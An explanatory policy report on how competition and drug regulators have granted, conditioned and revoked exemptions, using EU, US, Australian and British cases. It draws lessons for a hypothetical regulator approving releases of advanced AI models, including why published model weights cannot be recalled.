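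| If uncertainty remains | A sufficiently likely gain can count | Unverified gains don't count | No approval without substantial evidence | More than negligible doubt about alternatives defeats the application |

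## How exemption claims were decided in practice

Firms that asked the European Commission to exempt an agreement succeeded about half the time until the end of April 2004, but none succeeded from then until at least the end of 2017. The Treaty's four conditions for exemption stayed the same, but a reform in May 2004 changed which agreements came before the Commission.

### Counting the decisions

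In *The Disappearance of Article 101(3) in the Realm of Regulation 1/2003*, Brook (2016) coded more than 800 Commission proceedings from 1958 to 2016, reading every case and recording the same facts about each, such as whether the exemption came up and whether the Commission accepted it. The collection includes formal decisions, informal opinions, press releases and brief references in annual reports, and every case counts equally. Legal scholars usually study leading cases, which are a poor guide to how often an ordinary claim succeeds.

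Before May 2004, the exemption came up in 60 percent of the proceedings, and the Commission accepted it in 48 percent of those. Afterwards, it came up in 22 percent, and the Commission never accepted it. Brook later extended the count to 2017 and broke it down by period.

| Period | Cases in which firms argued for exemption | Exemptions granted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1977 | 78 | 33 | 42% |
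| 1978–1987 | 97 | 39 | 40% |
| 1988–April 2004 | 154 | 90 | 58% |
| May 2004–2017 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate peaked just before it fell to zero. If each later claim had still had an even chance of success, 45 failures in a row would happen about once in 35 trillion attempts, so bad luck doesn't explain the drop.

Brook counted only individual exemptions and had little information on cases that the Commission closed without publishing anything. The 48 percent is therefore the success rate in published cases, not the share of all requests that ended well for the firms.

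### Notify and wait

When six countries negotiated the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s, French law judged agreements after the fact and separated good ones from bad. The German negotiators wanted to ban agreements between competitors outright. The drafters combined a general prohibition with an exception, and postponed deciding how to apply the exception. In 1962 the member states largely adopted the German answer. Only the Commission could grant an exemption, and firms had to notify it of their agreements to get one.

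Firms notified far more agreements than the Commission could examine. By 1967 it had a backlog of more than 37,000. From its first decision in 1964 until April 2004, it completed an average of about 14 published proceedings a year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than 2,500 years. Firms had good reason to notify even harmless agreements, because the Commission generally couldn't fine them for carrying out a notified agreement while they waited for a decision.

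Many of these agreements were near-identical distribution contracts, for which the Commission wrote its first block exemption in 1967. It settled most of the others informally, often with a "comfort letter" in which officials wrote that they saw no reason to act and were closing the file. Comfort letters were quick, but they didn't bind national courts, and the Commission seldom published them, so other firms couldn't learn from them. According to Brook, the Commission relied on the exemption in about 30 percent of the cases it closed this way from 1990 to April 2004.

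As late as 1993, the Commission insisted that it alone could weigh such complex questions. In 1999, it proposed to abolish notification and share the task with national authorities and courts. Its staff had been spending much of their time on agreements that firms submitted voluntarily, while secret price fixers submitted nothing. The European Union was also about to admit ten more countries, whose firms would have submitted more agreements. Under the new system, firms assess their own agreements and authorities choose which ones to investigate.

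### Why the exemptions disappeared

Brook found that firms argued for exemptions, and the Commission granted them, in record numbers between 1999 and April 2004, even though the Commission had announced in 1999 that it would judge exemptions on economic grounds. The fall came only when the procedure changed, which suggests that stricter standards weren't the cause. They can't be entirely ruled out, because the Commission's 2004 guidelines, which largely limited which benefits count, arrived at almost the same time as the new procedure.

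Some scholars blame the burden of proof, which Regulation 1/2003 explicitly placed on the firms. Brook accepts that this could have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because in 1984 the European Court of Justice had already required firms to produce evidence for an exemption.

A better explanation is that the Commission turned to obvious cartels, and firms that have confessed to fixing prices have little reason to argue that consumers benefited. The Commission prohibited an average of two cartels a year in the 1990s and 6.5 a year from the early 2000s. In 81 percent of its infringement decisions after the reform, firms had confessed in return for leniency, settled for a lower fine, or both.

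In the remaining infringement decisions, however, firms argued for an exemption 82 percent of the time and always lost, because an infringement decision is by definition one in which the defense failed. The Commission has said that if it finds an agreement could qualify, it will not bring a case, or will close the one it has opened. It can declare such an agreement lawful, but Brook found no case in which it had done so. A successful defense therefore usually produces no decision for a researcher to count.

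The Commission also closed cases by accepting commitments, which are binding promises to change an agreement. For example, German soccer officials had notified the Commission of their joint sale of media rights under the old system, hoping for an exemption. In 2005 the Commission accepted changes to the arrangement without deciding whether the original was legal. Brook found that most commitments came from regulated or newly opened markets, technology and finance, much the same sectors where the Commission used to grant exemptions.

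The last possibility is that good agreements went ahead unchallenged. This must be true of many agreements, but Brook doubts that firms judged their own agreements almost perfectly, given that even the authorities disagree about which benefits count. Authorities probably left alone a mixture of good and bad agreements, and nobody knows the proportions.

### National authorities

National authorities have carried out about 90 percent of European enforcement against restrictive agreements since 2004, so the Commission's count of zero covers only a small part of it. Brook's 2022 book therefore uses a much wider dataset. It contains more than 3,100 cases, coded on 41 variables, from the Commission, the European courts, and the authorities and courts of five countries, according to *Non-Competition Interests in EU Antitrust Law*, Lecchi's 2023 review of the book.

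The five authorities accepted 20 of the 197 exemption claims that they discussed between May 2004 and 2017, or about 10 percent.

| Authority | Exemption argued | Accepted | Benefits it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50 | 3 | Broad at first, narrower from 2009 |
| Germany | 43 | 3 | In between, with allowance for national schemes |
| Hungary | 60 | 10 | Narrow economic benefits |
| Netherlands | 25 | 4 | Broad, including social and environmental benefits |
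| United Kingdom | 19 | 0 | Narrow economic benefits |

Two similar cases show that the benefits counted can depend on which authority reviews the claim. In 2014, the Dutch authority cleared a plan by banks to keep unprofitable cash machines in rural areas, and counted the social benefit of access to cash. In 2012, the British authority assessed recommended rates for laying broadband cables across farmland. It considered cost savings and service quality but not the social value of connecting remote villages. In ProMarket, Brook concludes that firms across Europe face considerably different standards.

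Two national reforms also support the idea that the number of acceptances depends on procedure. Most of the agreements that the Hungarian authority accepted came to it through a national notification system. After Hungary abolished that system in July 2005, the authority rarely accepted another. The French authority originally had to investigate every possible infringement and give reasons for its decision. A 2009 reform let it choose its cases, and it soon stopped issuing findings that agreements met the conditions. This is weak evidence by itself because both countries had so few acceptances, but it fits what happened at the Commission.

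### What selection does to a success rate

Suppose 100 agreements restrict competition and 60 of them meet the four conditions. If firms must notify all 100 and the authority judges them correctly, 60 percent succeed. Suppose instead that firms assess themselves and the authority investigates only the 20 agreements that look worst. It prohibits the 18 that fail the conditions and drops the other two cases without publishing decisions. The published success rate is then zero, even though all 60 agreements that meet the conditions remain in force, along with 22 that don't.

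The rate can mislead in the other direction too. If preparing an application is expensive and only firms with good agreements apply, the same authority applying the same test will approve every application. Outsiders would likewise learn little about an AI regulator's strictness from its approval rate unless they also knew which releases developers had withdrawn or never proposed.

### Block exemptions

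Most agreements that need an exemption probably get it from a block exemption, but nobody can count them because firms don't have to file anything. Under the 2014 block exemption for technology licenses, a company could license its patented battery design to a manufacturer if the two competed and had a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, or if they didn't compete and neither had more than 30 percent.

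The license also could not contain any of a list of hardcore restrictions. If the company dictated the manufacturer's battery prices, the whole agreement lost its protection. If the license contained a less serious clause, such as a duty to hand over exclusive rights to any improvement, only that clause lost protection.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Commission Regulation (EU) N° 316/2014* (2024) explains a further test in the Commission's guidelines for companies above the market-share limits. An infringement is unlikely if the license contains no hardcore restrictions and at least four other independently controlled technologies could replace the licensed one at a similar cost. Companies can therefore check most licenses without asking an official, though they may still argue about how to define the market.

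Each block exemption expires on a fixed date, and the Commission evaluates it before deciding whether to renew it. For technology licenses, the Commission consulted companies and national authorities, held a workshop and commissioned a study. It acknowledged that participation in the study was low and that data on some of the rules' effects were poor. One of its main questions was whether the rules still gave companies legal certainty. A consultation is a much better way to find that out than to find out whether consumers had gained from the licenses.

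The European Commission's *Regulation 2026/877* (2026) cites an "overall positive experience" with the old rules as a reason for renewing them. The Commission adopted the new rules on April 16, 2026, according to its *Technology licensing agreements*, two weeks before the old ones expired. Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026) notes that existing agreements have until April 30, 2027, to comply. The new rules don't exempt groups of companies that negotiate licenses jointly, but the Commission has written guidance for them.

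The Commission uses market share as a crude substitute for proof of benefit. Small firms can therefore keep a useless agreement, while large firms have to defend even an excellent one individually. The Commission accepts these errors because small firms can seldom do much harm, and because it had already found it impossible to examine every agreement.

### American merger cases

American courts have often considered claims that a merger would bring efficiencies, but no federal appeals court appears to have approved an otherwise illegal merger on efficiencies alone.

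In 2000 the baby-food makers Heinz and Beech-Nut tried to merge. Together they had about a third of the American market, and Gerber had most of the rest. They said that moving Beech-Nut's production into Heinz's modern, half-empty factory would cut Beech-Nut's processing costs by 43 percent and help them compete with Gerber. The trial judge accepted this argument. In *FTC v. H.J. Heinz Co.* (2001), an appeals court disagreed, because a merger in such a concentrated market required proof of "extraordinary" efficiencies. The 43 percent applied to only part of the cost of making the food, and Heinz could have improved its recipes by spending more on product development instead of buying a competitor.

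The health insurer Anthem wanted to buy its rival Cigna for $54 billion. It predicted medical savings of about $2.4 billion a year because Cigna's customers would get the lower rates Anthem paid doctors and hospitals. In *United States v. Anthem* (2017), an appeals court blocked the merger by two votes to one. The majority doubted that American law allows an efficiencies defense at all, and found that even if it does, Anthem had not shown that the savings were both verifiable and achievable only through the merger. The dissenting judge, Brett Kavanaugh, thought the evidence clearly showed savings for employers.

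Efficiencies can still help when the companies have other good arguments. In 2020 a trial judge allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint, partly because the combined network would be faster and cheaper to run. The judge also relied on Sprint's weakness as a competitor and on a plan to establish Dish as a new competitor.

These cases make merger approval look harder than it is, because American officials let most mergers proceed without going to court. Officials consider efficiency claims privately, and judges mainly see the ones that officials found unpersuasive.

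Courts seldom weigh the benefits of ordinary agreements. *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier, 2009) examined 222 American cases decided over about ten years. In 97 percent of them, the challenger lost at the first step by failing to prove harm to competition, and courts balanced harms against benefits in only 2 percent. Because challengers so rarely proved harm, the firms' burden of proving benefits mattered little in practice.

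### Australian authorizations

Firms that ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission to authorize an agreement usually succeed. The regulator publishes the application, invites comments and issues a draft decision before the final one. It normally has six months to decide, and if it misses the deadline for an ordinary agreement, the application counts as approved.

Australia's competition regulator sometimes refuses exemptions. In 2017 it refused to let four banks bargain jointly with Apple for access to the iPhone's contactless payment chip and boycott Apple Pay together while they negotiated. The regulator accepted that access could increase competition in mobile payments, but it feared that the plan would distort competition elsewhere and was not satisfied that the benefits outweighed the harm.

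The high approval rate is partly due to selection. Firms can discuss a proposal with officials before applying, and can withdraw after an unfavorable draft decision. Many applicants have been small businesses, such as farmers who want to bargain jointly with a large buyer, and their agreements are unlikely to do much harm. Since 2021 most businesses with a turnover below A$10 million have been able to bargain jointly after filing a short notice, without proving a public benefit. Australia thus exempted a whole category of routine cases, as the European Commission had done for distribution contracts in 1967.

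### Britain's Restrictive Practices Court

In Britain, judges decided exemption claims. Under a 1956 law, firms had to register their restrictive agreements, and the new Restrictive Practices Court presumed that each was against the public interest. To keep an agreement, its members had to prove at least one of seven permitted benefits, known as "gateways", and then show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

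An early case showed how demanding this was. Cotton spinners had agreed on minimum prices and argued that ending the agreement would cause serious unemployment in the mill towns. In 1959 the Court accepted this argument, which satisfied one of the gateways, but ruled that the harm from higher prices and wasted capacity was greater. In response, firms abandoned or rewrote most of the more than 2,000 registered agreements without a hearing. The Court upheld only about a dozen.

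A few strict rulings therefore had the effect of thousands, which is about the best result that can be expected from a system of individual proof. But some industries replaced their price agreements with arrangements to exchange price information, which the law did not cover until 1968.

The most famous agreement to survive was the Net Book Agreement, under which publishers stopped shops from selling most books below the cover price. In 1962 the Court found that without the agreement Britain would have fewer well-stocked bookshops, fewer titles and higher prices. The book trade later changed, and several large publishers abandoned the agreement in 1995. In 1997 the Court held that it was no longer in the public interest.

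The European Commission refused in 1988 to exempt the same agreement as it applied to books traded between Britain and Ireland. The European Court of Justice overturned that refusal in 1995, partly because the Commission had not dealt properly with the British court's findings. That left publishers without a settled answer after more than 30 years of litigation.

### Capacity, delay and predictability

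Ending notification removed the backlog, but the remaining cases were still slow. The Commission's investigations into restrictive agreements and abuses of market power take five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). One aim of the current revision of Regulation 1/2003 is to speed up procedures. The International Chamber of Commerce supports keeping self-assessment in its *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation*, and understands that the Commission intends to keep it.

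An AI regulator would receive far fewer than 37,000 applications, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But each application would be much harder to assess than a distribution contract, and a five-year review would outlast several generations of models. The regulator would therefore need a way to handle routine releases in bulk, as Europe and Australia eventually did with routine agreements.

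Deciding many cases doesn't by itself make the law predictable. The Commission granted 162 individual exemptions in four decades, but Brook finds that it never settled which benefits count, because it adapted its reasoning to each case. Its later silence left firms no better informed. Published reasons matter even when an authority approves a request, and one short of staff will be tempted to skip them.

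A deadline like Australia's would limit delay, but the regulator would need a rule for what happens if it passes without a decision. If applications were then approved automatically, a developer could get approval by submitting more evidence than the staff could read in time. Automatic refusal would let the regulator block a useful release without explaining why.

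## Permission on conditions: monitoring, expiry and revocation

A regulator that runs out of time can permit a release for a limited period instead of approving it permanently or refusing it. It can require the developer to deliver certain benefits, then decide again once people have used the product. This makes sense when a refusal would keep something valuable from people who need it now, or when the missing evidence can only come from use.

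A conditional permission needs promises that someone can measure. A hospital that promises fewer infections than in 2017 gives the regulator a measure and a baseline, while one that promises "better care" can hardly fail. The firm also has to report its results and justify the permission again when it expires. The regulator needs the power to withdraw the permission, and a firm that doubts the regulator would ever use this power has little reason to keep its promises.

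How much a conditional permission is worth depends heavily on that last power. Take the earlier example, in which a benefit of 10 and a harm *H* of 90 meant that a regulator making a permanent decision had to be more than 90 percent sure. Now suppose the regulator reviews the deployment after a fraction *f* of the harm has occurred, and withdraws a harmful one with probability *r*. The expected harm from a bad deployment is then

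*H*[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)]

If a tenth of the harm occurs before the review and the regulator always withdraws a harmful deployment, the expected harm falls from 90 to 9, and the regulator needs to be only 47 percent sure. If it withdraws only half of the harmful deployments, the expected harm is 49.5 and it needs to be 83 percent sure. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence in return for a later review is therefore relying on a high *r*, the share of harmful deployments it withdraws. Three American programs, for hospitals, airlines and medicines, give some idea of how high *r* is likely to be.

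### Certificates of public advantage

Federal antitrust law does not apply when a state clearly chooses to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the result. Some states use this exemption to let rival hospitals merge. If a state expects the benefits to outweigh the loss of competition, it issues a "certificate of public advantage", and the hospitals accept conditions such as price caps and spending commitments. About two dozen states have passed such laws at some point, according to KFF Health News' *The Only Hospital in Town*.

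The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which challenges hospital mergers under federal law, opposes these certificates. Its staff reviewed their history in a policy paper, FTC (2022), and counted ten approvals. Seven were for mergers between the only two general hospitals in an area.

One of the seven was in Asheville, North Carolina, where two hospitals merged in 1998 to form Mission Health. The state capped Mission's costs and profit margin and supervised it for nearly 20 years. Mission still raised its prices at least 20 percent more than similar hospitals between 1996 and 2008. A margin cap is a weak limit on prices because it lets a hospital charge more whenever it spends more. With a 5 percent margin, a hospital whose costs are $95 can charge $100, and if its costs rise to $114, it can charge $120.

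In 2015 the North Carolina legislature repealed the law after lobbying by Mission, and supervision ended the next year. Mission's prices then rose by another 38 percent before HCA Healthcare, a for-profit company, bought it in 2019. The state had approved the merger partly to keep out-of-state, for-profit companies from buying the local hospitals.

In Great Falls, Montana, supervision seems to have worked while it lasted. The state let the town's two general hospitals merge into Benefis Health System in 1996 and capped its revenue. Benefis's prices closely followed those of hospitals in towns that still had two competitors. In 2007 the legislature passed a bill ending the arrangement, at Benefis's urging and over the objections of the state attorney general. Prices then rose by at least 20 percent.

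The table gives the changes in hospital prices that the FTC reports, compared with similar hospitals elsewhere.

| Hospital | Under supervision | After supervision ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mission, North Carolina | At least 20% in one study, 25% on average in another | Another 38% |
| Benefis, Montana | Close to its peers | At least 20% |
| Southern Maine Medical Center | 8–13%, not statistically significant | Almost 50% |
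| Maine Medical Center, same owner but no conditions | 38% | 62% |
| Palmetto, South Carolina | No more than its peers | No separate estimate |

These are only a few hospitals, and the results depend on which hospitals they are compared with. But the pattern is hard to dismiss. In Maine, the state limited the profit margin of the hospital that MaineHealth was acquiring but put no conditions on the company's main hospital 20 miles away, where prices rose sharply. Palmetto, the only system whose prices stayed in line with those of similar hospitals and did not jump later, still had local competitors, so supervision may have done little to hold its prices down.

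FTC staff also wrote that they knew of no proven benefits from any certificate. This is weaker evidence than the price studies, because it partly reflects how little anyone has measured and because the FTC has an interest in the matter, since certificates limit its powers. Still, the hospitals had promised these benefits in return for a monopoly, and after 25 years there should have been a study showing that they had delivered them.

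When a certificate expired or a legislature repealed it, the hospitals were freed from their obligations but stayed merged, whereas the holder of an expired license normally has to stop the licensed activity. By then the hospitals had sold buildings, combined departments and merged their staffs, and the FTC considered it no longer practical to challenge the mergers. Mission and Benefis therefore had good reason to lobby for their certificates to end early.

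The effects in Asheville have lasted. *Same Knee Surgery, Twice the Price* (Whoriskey, 2026) reports that one insurance plan paid about $40,000 for a knee replacement at Mission and about $16,000 at a hospital little more than an hour's drive away. This one comparison can't separate the effect of the merger from that of the sale to HCA or other causes, but it fits the earlier studies. The state also has an agreement from the 2019 sale to rely on, but HCA now disputes the state's authority to enforce it, according to *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (North Carolina Health News, 2026).

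### Ballad Health's record

The largest of these monopolies is still under supervision. In 2018 Tennessee and Virginia let two hospital systems in Appalachia merge into Ballad Health, which runs 20 hospitals and is the only nearby choice for most of the roughly 1.1 million people in its area. Ballad agreed to limit its prices and to spend $308 million over ten years on services such as mental health care and rural clinics, in addition to what its predecessors had been spending. Each year, both states decide whether the benefits still outweigh the lost competition, and they have always concluded that the benefits do.

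Ballad has kept many of these promises. It has largely kept its rural hospitals open, which was a central reason for the merger, and residents of Lee County, Virginia, have a hospital again. Tennessee's COPA Monitor found in its *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026) that Ballad had stayed within its price limits in the year ending June 2025. Spending on mental health was $4.1 million behind schedule but catching up. The state had refused to count nearly $1 million in expenses that Ballad had tried to add after the year ended.

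The quality of care is more doubtful. Ballad did better than in 2017 on 10 of 18 target measures and worse on seven, and one had no baseline. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026) records an 80 percent fall in pressure ulcers, but the share of patients willing to recommend their hospital fell from 73.7 percent in 2017 to 60.5 percent. The monitor invited randomly chosen patients to three meetings, and nobody came. He then sent a survey to about 300 patients. Of the 40 who answered whether they would recommend Ballad, 36 said yes. The 60.5 percent figure comes from a larger survey, so it is better evidence than these few replies.

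Some of the reported gains also lack a proper comparison. The health department counts a large fall in smoking during pregnancy as progress toward Ballad's goals. In the Tennessee counties that Ballad serves, the rate fell from about 25 percent in 2014 to 8.9 percent in 2024. But it fell by about the same proportion in similar counties elsewhere in the state, from 22.6 to 8.0 percent, so the merger may have had no effect on it.

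Tennessee has responded to missed targets mainly by changing them. KFF Health News' *Ballad Health’s Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar* reported that Ballad fell short of about three-quarters of the state's quality goals over four years. The state then renegotiated the terms in private. It kept the requirement of "clear and convincing" evidence of a public benefit but lowered the score that meets it from 85 out of 100 to 70. Ballad can get up to 20 points just for submitting data, and officials can add 5 at their discretion. With all 25 of those points, it would need only 45 of the other 80 to reach 70.

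The new terms give more weight to quality. The state says quality's share of the score doubled from 20 to 40 percent. KFF Health News counted only points directly tied to the care patients receive, and found that their share rose from 5 to 32 percent. But the state also reset the baselines and won't publish the new ones until 2027, a year before the ten-year agreement ends. It gave Ballad no score for the 2025 fiscal year but still concluded that the merger provided a public advantage.

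Charity care followed a similar course. The original terms required more than $100 million a year in free or discounted treatment. Ballad missed that figure five years in a row, by about $194 million in total, and Tennessee waived the requirement every time, according to KFF Health News. For the 2024 fiscal year, the Tennessee Department of Health reported $106.6 million. In 2025 Ballad provided $65.8 million, when the requirement was $45.5 million. These figures may not be comparable, because the current terms define charity care by one line of a tax form, and a narrower definition could account for much of the drop. This makes it hard for patients to tell whether Ballad gives away more care than it used to.

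Ballad and its predecessors also helped set many of the standards. The Virginia Department of Health's *Virginia State Health Commissioner’s Annual Decision Regarding the Ballad Health Cooperative Agreement* (2026) says that the state's 49 conditions largely follow commitments the applicants themselves proposed. In Tennessee, the monitor wanted to know whether Ballad was investing enough in buildings and equipment. Credit-rating agencies' figures suggested a norm of 109 to 122 percent of depreciation, but a consultant hired by Ballad looked at rural systems and found a norm of 103 percent. The rural comparison may well be fairer, and Ballad's average of 77 percent for 2019 to 2024 fell short even of that norm. But a supervisor that lets a company commission the benchmark it is judged against will find it hard to know when the benchmark is wrong.

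Supervision also costs money, and legislators lose interest. Virginia has two full-time employees working on the Ballad agreement. West Virginia approved a hospital merger in 2016, and soon afterwards its legislature halved the supervising agency's budget and removed the board members who had approved the merger.

### Immunity for airline alliances

The U.S. Department of Transportation can shield agreements between American and foreign airlines from antitrust law. Its test resembles the one for the European exemption. An agreement that substantially reduces competition can survive only if it is necessary for a serious transportation need or important public benefits, and no reasonably available alternative would do much less harm to competition. Under the statute, opponents must prove the harm and the existence of a less harmful alternative, and the airlines must prove the need or the benefits.

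The main claimed benefit is cheaper connecting flights. Suppose a passenger flies from Denver to Frankfurt on one airline and on to Prague on another. Each leg costs its airline $150 per passenger, and the number of passengers is 1,200 minus the total fare in dollars. If the airlines set their prices separately, each charges $450, or $900 in total, because neither considers that its high price also loses customers for the other. If they set one fare together, they maximize their joint profit at $750. The passenger saves $150, and the airlines earn more.

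On a route that both airlines fly nonstop, the same cooperation removes a competitor and can raise the fare. So an alliance may help connecting passengers and hurt those who fly between the airlines' hubs, and the two groups are mostly different people.

Economists disagree about how large these effects are. In *The Price Effects of International Airline Alliances* (2000), Brueckner and Whalen found that alliance partners charged about 25 percent less for connecting trips than non-allied airlines. They also estimated that an alliance between former competitors would raise fares between their hubs by about 5 percent, though that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

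Gillespie and Richard, writing for the Justice Department in 2011, challenged the case for antitrust immunity. They found that immunity reduced competition on transatlantic routes where the partners had both flown nonstop, and that fares on those routes were higher when fewer independent airlines served them. They also found that partners could offer low connecting fares without immunity. Airlines in an ordinary alliance can cooperate, for example by selling seats on each other's flights, without permission to fix prices together.

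This largely explains how both papers could be right about connecting passengers. Brueckner and Whalen compared allied airlines with unallied ones, which shows what alliances achieve. Whether to grant immunity is a narrower question, and answering it requires comparing alliances that have immunity with alliances that don't. If an alliance without immunity already delivers the lower fare, immunity isn't indispensable and the airlines can't claim the saving as a benefit of immunity.

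In 2017, Calzaretta, Eilat and Israel supported the airlines' position, finding that closer cooperation, including immunized joint ventures, lowered connecting fares further without a significant increase on nonstop routes where partners overlapped. All three authors worked at Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that had advised airlines seeking immunity. That is no reason to dismiss their results, but the studies' findings conflict on the points that decide whether immunity is justified, and the department has been granting it since 1993.

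### The attempt to end the Delta–Aeroméxico venture

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation approved a joint venture between Delta and Aeroméxico, in which the airlines share revenue regardless of which one flies the passenger. The department analyzed 1,687 city pairs and found that the venture would increase the number of viable competitors in 15 markets. It expected fewer competitors only in small markets with less than 1 percent of passengers. It was most concerned about Mexico City's Benito Juárez airport, where the partners would control almost half of the takeoff and landing slots. The department made them give up 24 pairs of slots there and limited their antitrust immunity to five years.

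When the airlines applied for renewal in March 2022, they reported that the venture had added 761 seats a day and opened six new routes. This is weak evidence because it comes from the airlines, doesn't cover fares, and doesn't show what each airline would have flown alone. The department extended the permission while it considered the application. The slow review favored the firms that already had permission, as late decisions on chemicals do under REACH.

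Meanwhile, the Mexican government cut capacity at the airport, took slots from US airlines and expelled cargo-only carriers. The department concluded that the joint venture was profiting from these restrictions and, in September 2025, ordered that its approval and immunity end in January 2026. The venture's airlines sued, and a court suspended the order before it took effect.

In August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the U.S. Department of Transportation's order ending its approval of the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture. *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the department had always examined whole markets before, but this time it relied on one airport without properly explaining why. That airport handles only 21 percent of flights between the two countries, according to DLA Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating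 the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture’s approval* (2026). Second, the department insisted on full compliance with a treaty opening the market to competition, although it had approved two ventures at a Tokyo airport partly exempt from a similar treaty.

The judges didn't decide whether the venture deserves its immunity. The venture's approval and immunity remain in effect, and the department could seek further review or issue a new order with a fuller analysis. Ten years after the department imposed a five-year limit, nobody has established whether the benefits occurred.

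Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed with the result but not with the first reason. In her view, a regulator that has analyzed a venture and keeps monitoring it may concentrate on the specific problem it identified at the start. Her rule is more practical, because a regulator that has to repeat its entire original analysis will seldom withdraw a permission. But the majority's rule protects firms that have invested in reliance on a permission if the agency changes its mind for poor reasons. A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by stating in the original permission which facts would end it and what analysis the regulator would then perform.

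### Accelerated approval of medicines

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while new drugs went through long trials. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug provides that benefit.

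This program has the best evidence of the three, because a randomized trial includes a comparison group. In JAMA in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. They focused on 46 uses that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2017, so that there had been more than five years to confirm each one's benefit.

| Outcome after more than five years | Number of 46 | Share |
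|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer or better life (overlaps with the rows above) | 20 | 43% |

The FDA therefore gave regular approval to at least nine uses without evidence that patients lived longer or better. For many of the conversions, it accepted another surrogate, often the time before the cancer grew again. Delaying that growth may be worthwhile, but it is not the benefit that companies were supposed to confirm under the program. The FDA also gave one drug regular approval for a use despite a negative trial.

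Even so, the FDA withdraws permission far more often than the hospital or airline regulators do, and it now does so faster. The same study found that the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the median time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

A company can profit by delaying a confirmatory trial. If a drug earns $300 million a year and the trial is likely to fail, each year of delay is worth close to $300 million to the company. In 2022 the inspector general of the U.S. health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had trials that were past their original completion dates, a few by more than five years.

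The drug Makena shows how long a withdrawal could take under the old rules. The FDA approved it in 2011 to prevent premature birth, after a trial in which 37 percent of treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those given a placebo. In 2019, results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women showed that the drug made no difference, with 11.0 percent of treated women and 11.5 percent of the others giving birth before 35 weeks.

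The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company had a right to a hearing, which took place two years later. The drug's defenders argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. That was partly because the approval let American women get the drug from their doctors, so they had little reason to risk a placebo. There was also no other approved drug for the purpose, and some doctors didn't want to leave their patients with nothing. The FDA ended the approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed.

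A law Congress passed in December 2022 addresses several of these problems. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, while patients still have a reason to enroll. By the time of approval, it must set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date, and companies must report their progress every six months. The law also replaces the formal hearing with a shorter procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA first used this procedure against Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma whose confirmatory trial suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it the following February. The case was an easy test of the procedure because the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and patients had other treatments.

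### What makes withdrawal possible

The FDA has better evidence, and a drug is also easier to remove. When the agency ends an approval, the company stops shipping the drug and patients switch to something else or go without. But a state that withdraws a hospital certificate would have to split one organization back into two. The airlines are in between. They still own their planes and could set their own fares again, though they predicted that ending the venture would put nonstop service at risk on 21 routes.

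| | Hospital mergers | Airline alliances | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mostly figures from before the merger, some since reset | The market before the venture | A control group in the confirmatory trial |
| Who supplies the results | The hospitals, with checks by state monitors | Mostly the airlines | The company, with FDA review |
| What happened at the deadline | Supervision ended and the merger stayed | The department extended the permission | Many trials ran late |
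| Main obstacle to withdrawal | Nobody can easily separate the hospitals | The regulator must justify a change of course | Patients and doctors rely on the drug |

Dependence on a product grows with time, even if the product doesn't work. Makena's patients relied on it because they believed in it and had no approved alternative, while Ballad's patients rely on it because the merger removed the alternative. A Tennessee regulator trying to punish Ballad for poor care would be threatening the region's only hospitals, and Ballad knows this. A complete break-up would be so drastic that the threat is hardly credible, which may be why the state waived requirements and lowered scores instead. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or an automatic price cut for each missed target, would be more credible.

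The regulator should also decide what happens if it does nothing. If a permission continues until someone ends it, the firm gains from every delay, and the regulator has to find the staff, evidence and political support to act. Automatic expiry gives the firm a reason to finish its studies on time, because it must prove the benefits again to keep its permission. But expiry works only if it ends the permitted activity. For the hospitals, that would have meant restoring competition. Regulators needed to plan for this before the merger, for instance by requiring the hospitals to keep separate management and accounts for the first few years.

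A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can shut off access and use its records to check whether the promised benefits occurred. But a regulator might hesitate to revoke permission once customers depend on the model. If 2,000 hospitals rely on it to find security flaws, for example, cutting them off might expose them to attackers who have other tools. The regulator could reduce that risk by limiting the scope and length of the first permission and requiring customers to have a substitute ready.

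These conditions don't work once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer also can't see how people use them, so it has little to report. A regulator can still forbid the next release, but *r* in the formula above is zero for the model already published. The threshold in the example therefore returns to 90 percent, and the regulator has to demand evidence that meets it before the weights are published.

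## How often promised benefits arrived

Economists have studied the promised benefits of mergers most closely, and the record is poor. Some mergers cut costs, usually by a few percent, but customers often paid more anyway. Medicines did better. When the U.S. government checked thousands of drugs already on sale, about two-thirds met its standard of proof.

### How to judge a realized benefit

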